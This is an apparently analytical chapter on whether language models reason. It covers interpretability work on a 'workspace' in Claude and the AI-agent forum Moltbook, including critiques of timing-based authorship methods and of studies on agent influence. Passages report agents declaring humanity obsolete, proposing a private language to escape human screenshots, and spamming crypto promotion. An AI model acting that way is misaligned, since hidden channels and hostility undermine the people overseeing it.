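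The words that the lens finds matter surprisingly much for reasoning, though the method might also seem circular, because it looks for words that a model is disposed to say and so is bound to find some. For 90 questions with a hidden step, the researchers built a probe for the unspoken concept without using the lens. Only 10 to 15% of the variation in that probe lay in the workspace, but swapping this part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping everything else did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also held the workspace fixed. Much of the information that the probe found therefore had little effect on the answer.

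Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. Neel Nanda, who works for its competitor Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on a model whose parameters are public. This matters because outsiders can't inspect Claude's parameters.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the result a landmark but question how close the match is. In people, information seems to enter the workspace suddenly and completely, or not at all, and in their first draft they objected that nobody had shown this in the model. Anthropic's researchers then gave the model artificial words that mixed two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other.

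About 25 words can be active in the model's workspace at once, though further analysis suggested that these amount to roughly six ideas. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. The brain sustains a thought by passing signals around in loops, whereas a transformer passes them through its layers once per token and has to generate text and process it as input to continue a line of reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events.

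The findings support the role-play view in one respect. The base model already has the workspace, but it isn't biased toward anyone's point of view. After post-training, reactions that suit the Assistant, such as concern about safety, appear in the workspace even while the model is reading the user's message. This fits Marks and colleagues' account of how post-training produces the Assistant.

The researchers also asked models to describe their stream of consciousness. When they removed the strongest workspace contents, the descriptions became detached and mechanical. So did the models' descriptions of other people's feelings, such as those of someone opening a letter from a long-lost friend. A model's account of its own feelings therefore seems to depend on much the same mechanisms as its account of anyone else's. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the work does not show whether Claude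 has subjective experiences, which seems right.

### What remains of "only autocomplete"

"Only autocomplete" is wrong if it means that models internally rely on nothing but associations between words. Othello-GPT used a representation of the board, and Claude used a representation of Texas to link Dallas to the state capital, Austin. A defender can still hold that form contains no meaning, because a board that exists only in a network's activations isn't connected to any real one. But that argument no longer supports the further claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that generated text isn't grounded in any model of the world.

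The evidence better supports a weaker version of the autocomplete view. Claude also had a direct association between Dallas and Austin, and it could write fluently with much of its workspace removed. The orbit network made excellent predictions without learning the general law that people would want it to. Models seem to contain both associations and more general methods, and to use whichever helps them predict or earn a reward. How much each contributes probably varies by task, so nobody can settle the question for all models at once.

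These findings don't show that models reason as people do. The addition example is evidence against it, since the model got the right answer by a method that few people would use. The workspace is better evidence of a similarity, but only in function, and different mechanisms can serve the same function. Researchers also chose most of these tasks because they are short enough to trace. None of these studies examined GPT-6 Astra, whose proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is much stronger evidence of ability than a sum or a rhyme. Mathematicians can check every line of that proof, but nobody yet knows how the network found it.

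## Moltbook: who wrote the posts that looked like a machine society

Unlike in the laboratory studies, it was often unclear whether a model had written what appeared on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days it had posts in which agents wondered whether they were conscious, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. Some people took it for the beginning of a machine society, but it later turned out that humans could post there too.

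### A forum that agents visited on a timer

Most of the agents used OpenClaw, the scaffold that runs a model at set times. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published the software in November 2025 and later named it Clawdbot. He changed the name to Moltbot after Anthropic complained that Clawdbot was too close to "Claude", then to OpenClaw three days later. "Molt" refers to lobsters moulting, which also explains the many lobster jokes on the forum.

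*Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht wanted his own agent to do more than answer email, so he had it build a forum modelled on Reddit. He says he wrote none of the code. Humans could read the forum, but only agents were supposed to post, comment and vote.

An owner told an agent to sign up for Moltbook and confirmed on Twitter that the agent was theirs. The agent read Moltbook's instruction file, SKILL.md, and returned to the site on a timer. SKILL.md also suggested topics, including something the agent had helped its human with, a tricky problem, and "AI/agent life". Another file, SOUL.md, described the agent's personality. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a study of three Moltbook agents, quotes OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md, which in July 2026 began "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." If the January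 version was similar, an agent that had read both files needed little originality to post about consciousness.

In the seventh post on Moltbook, an agent called Dominus asked whether it experienced anything when it researched a topic and updated its memory, or was "just executing instructions". The next day another agent announced that the Church of Molt was open, with 63 seats left for prophets. This became Crustafarianism, which soon had five tenets, a scripture and a website. Other agents published the manifesto of a "Claw Republic". After one agent complained that humans were taking screenshots, others proposed a private language.

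The most popular posts were often more ordinary. In *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander's collection of his favourites on Astral Codex Ten, the post with the most votes described a routine programming job done well. In the runner-up, written in Chinese, an agent described being embarrassed at forgetting things and registering a second account because it had forgotten the first.

### What people made of it

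Elon Musk said Moltbook marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. The screenshots he was quoting were fake, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Karpathy later called the site a "dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their own computers. His warning was about security, so it isn't clear how much he had changed his mind about the agents.

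The Economist offered a more mundane explanation, which was that models are trained on a great deal of social media, so agents on a forum will probably reproduce it. In MIT Technology Review, Will Douglas Heaven called Moltbook "AI theater". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wasn't surprised by the posts. He told Huamani that an agent asked to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment with science-fiction tropes about AI.

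The software developer Simon Willison told the New York Times that the agents were playing out science fiction from their training data, and called the content "complete slop". He also said it was evidence that agents had become significantly more powerful over the previous few months. These judgments are compatible, because to post, an agent has to follow the site's instructions, register, operate the interface and keep coming back, which takes ability even if the posts are worthless.

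Alexander was more impressed. He thought Moltbook fell somewhere between AIs imitating a social network and AIs having one. The agents, he wrote, were in some sense "playing themselves", because each was simulating an AI agent whose experiences it had really had. One agent, whose owner used it to remind an Indonesian-speaking family of prayer times, kept offering other agents an Islamic perspective. Alexander took this as evidence that its work had put it in that frame of mind, at least until its context changed, but not that it had a religion. This is close to the role-play view, except that the character's history is partly true.

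### Owners, impostors and fake screenshots

Musk's and The Economist's readings both depend on agents having written the posts, which soon looked doubtful. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database exposed, so anyone with the technical skill could have posted as any agent or altered existing posts. They also found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. A Wired journalist joined the site and posted there himself.

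The figure of 1.5 million agents was also misleading because most of them never posted, and Nagli said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. A study of the first two weeks found 55,932 agents that had posted or commented and 18,651 owner accounts, or about three agents per owner. The ratio of 88 to one that made headlines is therefore a poor guide to the agents people were reading.

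Some of the most famous Moltbook material was never on the site. Platformer reports that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake, including one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Several posts about agents wanting to talk in private seem to have been ads for commercial services.

Moltbook went offline to repair its security and reset every agent's credentials. Later in February it added a puzzle to check that users were AIs. Models can solve the puzzle much faster than people, but a person could have a model solve it. Lewis reports that Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing to prove that it was an AI. It probably was one, since it had once posted two comments of more than 700 characters within a thousandth of a second of each other. Meta bought the site in March.

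Still, humans can't have typed everything. Alexander pointed out that too many comments arrived too quickly for that. He also had his own agent take part, and its comments were much like the rest. This shows agents could write such comments, but not that they wrote any particular one.

### Timing as a clue to authorship

The best-known attempt to separate the agents from the humans came out within two weeks of the launch. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, Li reasoned, while a person who prompts an agent will do so whenever they feel like it. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the times between an account's posts:

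$$\text{CoV} = \frac{s}{\bar{x}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the intervals, $\bar{x}$ is their mean and $s$ is their standard deviation. For example, suppose two invented accounts each post five times in 16 hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. The mean is 4, the squared deviations add up to 2, and $s$ is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, so the CoV is about 0.20. The second leaves gaps of 1, 1, 13 and 1 hours. The mean is also 4, but the squared deviations add up to 108, so $s$ is 6 and the CoV is 1.5.

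Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent, one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as mixed. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed to calculate it. Of these, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. The other 82% of accounts posted too little to classify, so the human-influenced group makes up only about 10% of all accounts.

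Posting at even intervals around the clock for a week is good evidence of a timer, as Lewis accepts. Uneven intervals are harder to interpret because an agent can post irregularly without human prompting. Lewis lists several ways this can happen: the agent replies at once when another agent mentions it, the site limits how often it can post, its owner shuts the laptop or runs out of paid tokens, or it visits the site without posting.

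Shutting the laptop overnight can by itself make an agent look human-influenced. An agent that posts unprompted every hour from nine to five and is switched off overnight has eight one-hour gaps and one 16-hour gap each day. The CoV of those gaps is about 1.8, which puts the agent well inside the human-influenced group.

Skipped visits also raise an agent's CoV. If an agent visits at even intervals and posts on each visit with probability $p$, independently of the other visits, its CoV is $\sqrt{1-p}$. To stay below 0.5, it has to post on more than three quarters of its visits. Li assumes visits are at least four hours apart because that is the minimum in Moltbook's instructions. But Schlicht said that agents checked the site about every 30 minutes, which is also OpenClaw's default timer setting. An agent that visits every half hour and posts once in four hours on average has $p = 1/8$ and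 a CoV of 0.94, which is almost high enough to put it in the human-influenced group.

Li's own data suggest that many agents didn't keep to a four-hour schedule. An agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit makes six posts a day, but the median agent in the autonomous group made 11.3. Several posts per visit wouldn't explain the difference, because bunched posts would have raised the CoV.

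A regular rhythm is also weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems. The table shows what the timing would probably look like in five imaginary cases:

| What the owner does | Who chooses the topic | Who writes the words | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the agent to its timer | The model, guided by its files | The model | Regular if it seldom skips a visit |
| Adds a standing order to promote a coin | The owner | The model | Regular if it seldom skips a visit |
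| Says "post whatever you like" now and then | The model | The model | Irregular |
| Dictates a post now and then | The owner | The owner | Irregular |
| Writes 50 posts and has a script publish them | The owner | The owner | Regular |

At best, timing shows what triggered a post. The public argument was about who had chosen the topic and the words.

### Signals that should have agreed

Li checked whether irregular timing went along with other signs of human involvement, as it should have if the method worked. One sign was content, such as advertising or phrases that suggest an assigned task. Another was an owner's Twitter account with no followers or an automatically generated name. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both.

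Li concludes that the signals capture separate dimensions of human influence, since an owner could have an agent advertise something on a regular schedule. That is possible, but one would expect the same result if the timing classes had little to do with human influence. Li had introduced the comparison as a check on those classes, and its failure should count at least somewhat against the method, because success would have counted in the method's favour.

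Li found 118 identical posts reading "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", all from accounts with very irregular timing. These count as human-influenced, and a human surely wanted them posted, but 118 copies of the same line look more like the work of a script than of a person typing.

The clearest manipulation Li found was in the comments, which the timing measure leaves out. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments in the first part of the study, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to one human operator, which seems likely, although the comments were more varied than usual. If so, one person was responsible for tens of thousands of automated comments.

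### The origins of six viral themes

Li also searched for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, classified the account behind it and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage:

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
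| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed evidence |

Li's most quoted result is that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But the method could classify only four of the accounts that started themes. If those four had been picked at random from the 9,838 accounts, the chance that none would be in the autonomous group is 0.847⁴, or about 51%, and the chance that at least three would be irregular is about 39%. The result is therefore close to what we would expect if timing had nothing to do with who starts a theme.

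The declines after the outage are also hard to interpret. Li takes a drop of more than half as a sign that humans had been sustaining a theme. Yet posts about "my human" fell further than posts about consciousness, and Li attributes that drop to an interruption to the site's own suggestions. Those suggestions also included agent life, so the interruption could explain some of the drop in posts about consciousness too. Tens of thousands of new accounts had also arrived in the meantime, and early jokes on a forum fade on their own.

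Li's reading of the posts themselves adds little, because models in 2026 could easily write what Li attributes to humans. Li says that the first post on consciousness, about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, was too sophisticated for an "untrained system", and that the absurd humour of the Church of Molt was typical of human writing.

Li doesn't name the account behind the error-correction post. It may well have been Dominus, since Lewis cites an early Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". On the night of 28 January, Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. Software evidently sent those comments, even if the account's posts were irregular and its owner had told it what to discuss.

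Alexander reports that a man claimed his agent had started the religion Crustafarianism "while I slept". The man isn't a neutral witness, since an owner enjoying the attention had an obvious reason to say so. Irregular timing doesn't refute his claim, because an agent can post at irregular times while its owner sleeps.

### The outage as a test

Li relies mainly on the outage to validate the timing groups. Because Moltbook had reset all credentials, owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the outage had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-run agents came back first.

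Elsewhere in the same paper, Li writes that scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed "before human operators re-engaged". Li's evidence is that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% around the time of the outage to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. The two sets of percentages could both be right, since one covers six hours and the other several days, but the explanations contradict each other on whether scheduled agents needed their owners to reconnect them. Li also doesn't explain why 36.9% of accounts are irregular here when the main result is 54.8%.

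The dates of the outage are also doubtful. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. Lewis, using a different copy of the forum's data, records activity by one agent at 00:51 UTC on 2 February, when the site should have been offline by either figure.

A more serious problem is that the outage makes timing irregular. An agent might post exactly every four hours for two days, lose 44 hours to the outage, and then post every four hours for two more days. It would have 24 gaps of 4 hours and one of at least 44, which gives a CoV of about 1.4, so it would be classified as "human-influenced" despite its regular schedule. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the outage. Without one, any agent that posted both before and after the outage would tend to look irregular, and agents that returned quickly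 would be overrepresented among the first to post. The 87.7% could then come largely from the way Li calculated it.

Li acknowledges that there were no posts of known authorship to test the method on. Li also warns that errors may remain, because the work went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools. A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could run some agents on timers, prompt others by hand, dictate posts to a third set, and see how often the CoV distinguished the three groups.

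### What can be said about authorship

Software published a large part of Moltbook, and models probably wrote most of that. Lewis's best example is void_watcher, an agent that had posted an invented language called Moltspeak. Three agents commented on the post, and about three minutes later void_watcher replied to all three within 1.1 seconds, addressing each agent's point. Nobody could have written the replies before the comments existed or typed them that fast. A person might have had a model draft the replies and then sent them together, but a model would still have written the words. But Lewis chose agents with strong signs of automation, so these cases don't show how common such agents were.

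Later studies didn't settle the proportion. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes, which suggests automation. But the study didn't check whether every account was non-human, and it limited its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

Humans and machines probably both shaped most posts. Owners write or approve the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares a Moltbook agent to a "programmable persona". The files constrain some agents more than others, since an owner may specify every topic or almost nothing.

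*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) measured how varied and distinctive agents' writing was over nearly five months, then interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. All 11 interviewees had given their agents guidance or source material. Owners whose agents stayed unusually varied tended to supply wider-ranging material and to change it when the posts became repetitive. Stepping in more often made no clear difference by itself. The interviews cover very few people, all of them volunteers, and the study can't show that the owners' efforts caused the variety. But the finding suggests that the posts most likely to catch a reader's eye also contain the most human material.

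There is usually no way to tell whether a human or an agent wrote a particular famous post. Li's 54.8% doesn't measure the share of Moltbook that humans wrote, and the 15.3% doesn't measure the share of agents that were real. There is good evidence that people faked some of the best-known screenshots and flooded the site with spam, but much weaker evidence that humans invented the religion or the talk of consciousness.

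### Why a human's post supports neither view

If a marketer wrote a post about a secret language, the post is equally likely whether or not models understand anything, so it favours neither the AGI view nor the autocomplete view. Learning that a human wrote it removes evidence that someone may have been relying on, but it doesn't show that models can only imitate. People who took Moltbook's fake posts as proof that agents only imitate made much the same mistake as people who took them as proof of a machine society.

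Doubt about authorship weakens good evidence as well. Suppose a post describes a working solution to a problem that nobody had written about before. Its probabilities are the same as those of the peer's correction in the earlier example, 0.6 on the AGI view and 0.1 on the autocomplete view. If an agent certainly wrote the post, the probability of the AGI view again rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. But if there is an even chance that a human wrote it, and a human would produce such a post with probability 0.9 on either view, the post has probability 0.75 on the AGI view and 0.50 on the autocomplete view. The probability of the AGI view then rises only to 0.60. These numbers are invented, but any real chance of a human author weakens the evidence.

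Authorship matters least for the posts about consciousness, which caused the most excitement. Agents are likely to talk about consciousness whichever view of them is correct, so even proof that Dominus wrote every word unprompted would give a reader little reason to prefer one view to another.

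## Moltbook: whether the agents influenced one another

Nobody can say who wrote most of Moltbook's famous posts, but the site holds enough text to test whether its agents influenced one another. If agents learned from one another, what an agent wrote should have depended on what it had read and on how others had received its earlier posts. Several teams looked for such effects across the whole site. Some concluded that agents responded strongly to each other, and others that they hardly responded at all. The teams disagree mostly because they measured different things.

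### Crowds that look human

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers Moltbook from its launch until 6 October 2026. Its data include about 4.2 million posts, 19.6 million comments and 185,000 accounts that posted or commented. The analysis excludes posts that bots had flooded with comments. These made up less than 1% of posts but held about half of the comments.

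The rest looked much like human social media. Most posts got little or no discussion, while a few got thousands of comments, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. De Marzo and colleagues fitted a curve on which posts with over 1,000 comments were about one seventeenth as common as posts with over 100. Relative to its size, a discussion grew about 17 times more slowly ten hours after the post than one hour after it, roughly in line with the tenfold slowdown that earlier research had found on Twitter.

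The three researchers suggest that agents may show complex collective behaviour like that of human groups. But a very simple rule also produces heavy tails. Suppose each new comment goes to a post that has none with probability $\rho$. Otherwise it joins an existing discussion, and a discussion with twice as many comments is twice as likely to get it. The share of discussions with $x$ comments then falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, where

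$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The social scientist Herbert Simon analysed this kind of rule in 1955, and it doesn't require anyone to understand a comment. Excluding the flooded posts, about 1.8 million posts on Moltbook had comments, roughly 9.6 million in total. That makes $\rho$ about 0.19 and the predicted $\alpha$ about 2.2. The measured $\alpha$ for posts with at least 100 comments was 2.22. The match is partly luck, because the rule doesn't account for fading attention, and another type of curve fits the full eight months better.

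People understand what they read, and they produce heavy tails too. A site that ranks posts by votes encourages heavy tails whoever its readers are. Heavy tails are therefore about equally likely on the AGI view and the autocomplete view, so they favour neither.

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reached a similar result with agents that had started writing on a small public wiki in June 2026. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The paper used simple models, each with one adjustable number, in which agents copy whatever the wiki shows them. These models reproduced the heavy-tailed distribution of how many agents met on a page.

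### Upvotes and replies

Upvotes were the clearest departure from human behaviour. If $S$ is the number of comments on a post and $U$ is the average number of upvotes for posts of that size, then

$$U \propto S^{\beta}$$

with $\beta$ about 0.79 on Moltbook and about 1 on Reddit. A Reddit discussion that is ten times larger has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has $10^{0.79}$, or about 6.2, times as many, and a discussion a hundred times larger has only about 38 times as many.

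De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested four explanations for the exponent being below 1 and rejected them all. Downvotes were only 0.31% of votes, so subtracting them changed almost nothing. The exponent stayed below 1 whether a post's author had high or low standing on the site. Late comments couldn't explain it, because upvotes and comments had both nearly stopped after a day. Arguments that drew replies but no approval couldn't explain it either, because the exponent was slightly lower where agreement outweighed disagreement.

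General reluctance to vote doesn't explain the exponent either, because it would reduce upvotes by the same proportion at every discussion size and leave $\beta$ at 1. Repeat commenting may explain it better. If each account has one vote per post but can comment as often as it likes, as on Reddit, a discussion with a few very talkative agents gains comments faster than votes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports 58,747 cases in the site's first 40 days in which an agent left five or more comments in a thread it hadn't started. Counting distinct commenters instead of comments would show whether repeat commenting accounts for the gap.

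Threads were also shallow. In those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three levels, and a thread with ten times as many comments was only about 1.3 times as deep. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who included small threads, found that in 85.6% of threads no comment got a reply. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the post's author never commented. (In their abstract they describe this as a share of authors, but it is a share of threads.) They report that authors on Reddit take part in roughly 30 to 40% of their own threads.

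These percentages probably overstate how rarely agents replied. Many threads had only one or two comments, which left little to answer. The researchers' software also missed some nested replies, where the post's author would usually answer a commenter. But it would have had to miss a great many to account for the whole difference from Reddit.

### A test for interaction without influence

An agent can take part in many discussions without any of them affecting what it writes later. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting effects, using data from Moltbook's launch to 8 February 2026. They define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any drift that would have occurred anyway.

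They used a program that converts a post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts of similar meaning, and calculated the distances between posts. To measure adaptation to feedback, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones:

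$$NP = (d'_{\text{bot}} - d_{\text{bot}}) - (d'_{\text{top}} - d_{\text{top}})$$

Here $d_{\text{top}}$ is the distance from the average of the current ten posts to the average of the popular three, and $d'_{\text{top}}$ is the same distance for the next ten posts. The other two terms are the corresponding distances to the unpopular posts. With invented numbers, if the distance to the popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the distance to the unpopular ones rises from 0.30 to 0.33, then $NP$ is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. A positive value means the agent moved towards what others had rewarded.

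The observed values centred on zero. They looked almost the same after the researchers shuffled the scores at random, which removes any real connection between a post and its reception.

Li and colleagues used a similar test to see whether agents were influenced by the posts they commented on. For each comment, the researchers compared the post with about 20 posts the agent had written before commenting and 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to it than the earlier ones. The results were largely the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The researchers call this "interaction without influence".

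The randomised comparisons make this good evidence against large, general effects, but smaller ones are still possible. With full windows, the tests need 20 and 40 posts from an agent, while the average author in the data had written seven or eight. The results therefore describe unusually prolific accounts, some of which may have been little more than posting scripts. The votes were also a poor signal. In Zerhoudi's larger dataset, more than half of all posts had no upvotes, so an agent's "best" and "worst" posts must often have been tied.

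Average meaning is also a crude measure. Suppose a comment tells an agent that a command in its backup script deletes the wrong folder, and the agent fixes the script that night. This kind of influence would favour the AGI view, but the agent's next 20 posts might be about something else.

Li and colleagues also looked for shared knowledge of who mattered on the site. They published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid references. The most influential accounts, measured by who commented on whom, also changed from day to day. The poor response to the 45 posts is weak evidence by itself, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 60% of all posts got no comment.

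### Why MoltNet found a strong response to rewards

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They tracked 148,000 agents until the end of February and reported that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They measured how much agents posted after their most upvoted post, and how far their later posts departed from their public descriptions of themselves. They didn't measure whether agents wrote more of what others had upvoted.

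Agents with the most karma, the site's running total of approval, made about 60% of their posts after their best-received one. For agents in the middle of the ranking, the share was about 35%. Feng and colleagues conclude that rewards encourage posting, most of all among popular agents.

Chance alone would produce part of this pattern. Suppose an agent's most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of its $n$ posts. The average share of its posts that come afterwards is then

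$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This share is 33% for an agent with three posts, 38% for one with four and nearly 50% for one with a hundred. If agents in the middle of the ranking had typically written only three or four posts, a share near 35% is what we would expect if rewards had no effect.

The 60% for popular agents is above chance, but the site's history could also explain it. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the share of posts that got any comment fell from 90% to 32% in early February, when the number of posts surged. An agent that joined early would probably have had its greatest success early, when others were more likely to notice it, and written most of its posts afterward.

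The change in content has a similar problem. For 71% of agents, posts after their most upvoted one were less similar to their stated persona than posts before it. But Feng and colleagues also found that agents generally drifted from their personas during their first week. Repeating the before-and-after comparison around a randomly chosen post from each agent's history would show whether upvotes added to this drift.

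A flood of token posts may also have contributed. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 posts in a fixed code format for creating a digital token called mbc-20, and such posts made up 57.2% of the whole dataset. An agent that started publishing them after its best-received post would seem to have abandoned its persona. Li and colleagues' data end the day before the flood.

The two papers' findings are therefore compatible, because agents could post more after a success, or stray from their usual subjects, without making their posts more like the ones that had succeeded. Li and colleagues' result on feedback is more reliable because they compared it with shuffled scores.

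MoltNet also reports that communities developed norms. In 130 of the 189 larger communities, a language model judged at least one group of similar posts to follow a clear convention. This shows that posts resembled each other, but not that agents learned the convention from one another. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create communities. Moltbook's communities were more uniform internally but less distinct from one another, and their content drifted further from their names over time. Similar models following similar instructions would produce this pattern even if agents never read each other's posts.

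The complaints about tokens are better evidence that agents reacted to other agents. In communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 ordinary-language posts about mbc-20, and about a third were complaints. One agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of code. The model couldn't have learned this from its training text, because it was a fact about the site that week. But the autocomplete view easily allows for a model noticing something in its context and objecting to it, and the paper doesn't show that the complaints changed any other agent's behaviour.

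Hostility also seemed to spread within threads. After a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. The agents may have influenced one another, or some subjects may provoke hostility in both posters and commenters.

### Six changes to the agents' instructions

Agents could hardly respond to replies and votes if nothing in their instructions led them to look. Moltbook agents regularly fetched a checklist from the site, heartbeat.md, and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old copies of this and two other instruction files from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and compared behaviour before and after six changes:

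| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | Their first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general forum | Such posts fell by 83% a day |
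| 25 February | Puzzle before posting; looser advice on following others | Posts rose by 160%, and the share of spam nearly doubled |
| About 1 March | New checklist: answer replies first, upvote what you enjoy, don't post just because time has passed | Posts fell by 48%; upvoted comments rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

They conclude that hard limits and explicit checklist steps change behaviour quickly, while soft advice has little effect. For example, the files had always recommended upvoting good posts, but the recommendation appeared only in a reference document until the March checklist made it a step.

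This is plausible, but several of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The limits of 8 February still allowed a new agent 20 comments on its first day, but the average fell from about 29 comments to 0.4, much further than the limit required. A more likely cause is the tens of thousands of accounts that joined at that time to create tokens and did little else.

The ban on cryptocurrency promotion coincided with a general collapse in posting. Promotional posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the general forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so all other posts in the forum fell by about 79%, nearly as much as the banned posts. Most of the drop in promotion would therefore probably have happened without the ban.

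The March checklist tested the idea most directly, with mixed results. The instruction not to post just because time had passed reads more like advice than a hard limit, but posting roughly halved after it was introduced. The instruction to answer replies first had no visible effect on how often authors joined their own threads, though the data cover only four days after the change. The share of comments that were upvoted rose by less than half a percentage point.

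Before March, the checklist in the instruction files had no step for reading replies to one's own posts, so an agent could have followed its instructions perfectly and never learned that anyone had answered it. Every example of how to post used the general forum, which ended up with 63.4% of all posts, many of them token spam.

### How a scaffold can make an agent look like a parrot

Zerhoudi and colleagues say Moltbook's agents have no real goals and no lasting memory between visits, but Li and colleagues list agent-level memory as a feature that sets Moltbook apart from earlier agent societies. Each description fits some agents, because an OpenClaw agent remembers only what it has saved in its notes.

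A person in the same position might look just as shallow. Suppose a witty, well-read writer lost all her memory every half hour and worked from a checklist: read some posts, perhaps comment, perhaps write something, and stop. She would never return to a conversation or form a friendship, and her later writing would show no trace of what she had read.

The absence of relationships on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about the models. But defenders of the autocomplete view can fairly reply that people find goals without a checklist. Someone who enjoyed a forum would look for replies without being told to. Agents with saved notes and a free half hour could have done the same, and few seem to have tried. This counts against claims that current agents have social motives of their own, but less against the claim in Nature, because Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent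 goals.

### Counting returned links

Reciprocity, the share of links that go both ways, seems a simple way to measure relationships. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 3.3% for Moltbook, and Feng and colleagues 2.9%. For people, Zerhoudi's team cites 22% on Twitter and 30 to 60% in other online communities.

The percentage depends partly on the formula. Let $L$ be the number of links, where a link means that one agent commented to another at least once, and $M$ the number of pairs with links in both directions. Zerhoudi's figures are $L$ = 1,151,825 and $M$ = 18,855. Each mutual pair contains two links, so the share of links that someone returned is

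$$\frac{2M}{L} = \frac{37{,}710}{1{,}151{,}825} \approx 3.3\%$$

A researcher who counted pairs instead would divide $M$ by $L - M$, the number of pairs with any contact, and report 1.7% from the same data.

A few spammers can also lower reciprocity across the whole network. Suppose ten agents form five pairs that answer each other, so all ten links are mutual. If one spammer comments to all ten and nobody answers, there are 20 links and reciprocity falls to 50%, although the original agents behave as before. In Li and colleagues' data, three accounts wrote about a quarter of all comments. Measured reciprocity therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers remove such accounts, as well as on how long the study lasts and what share of nested replies they collect. The two Moltbook datasets differ on some of these points, so the gap between 2.9% and 3.3% probably means nothing.

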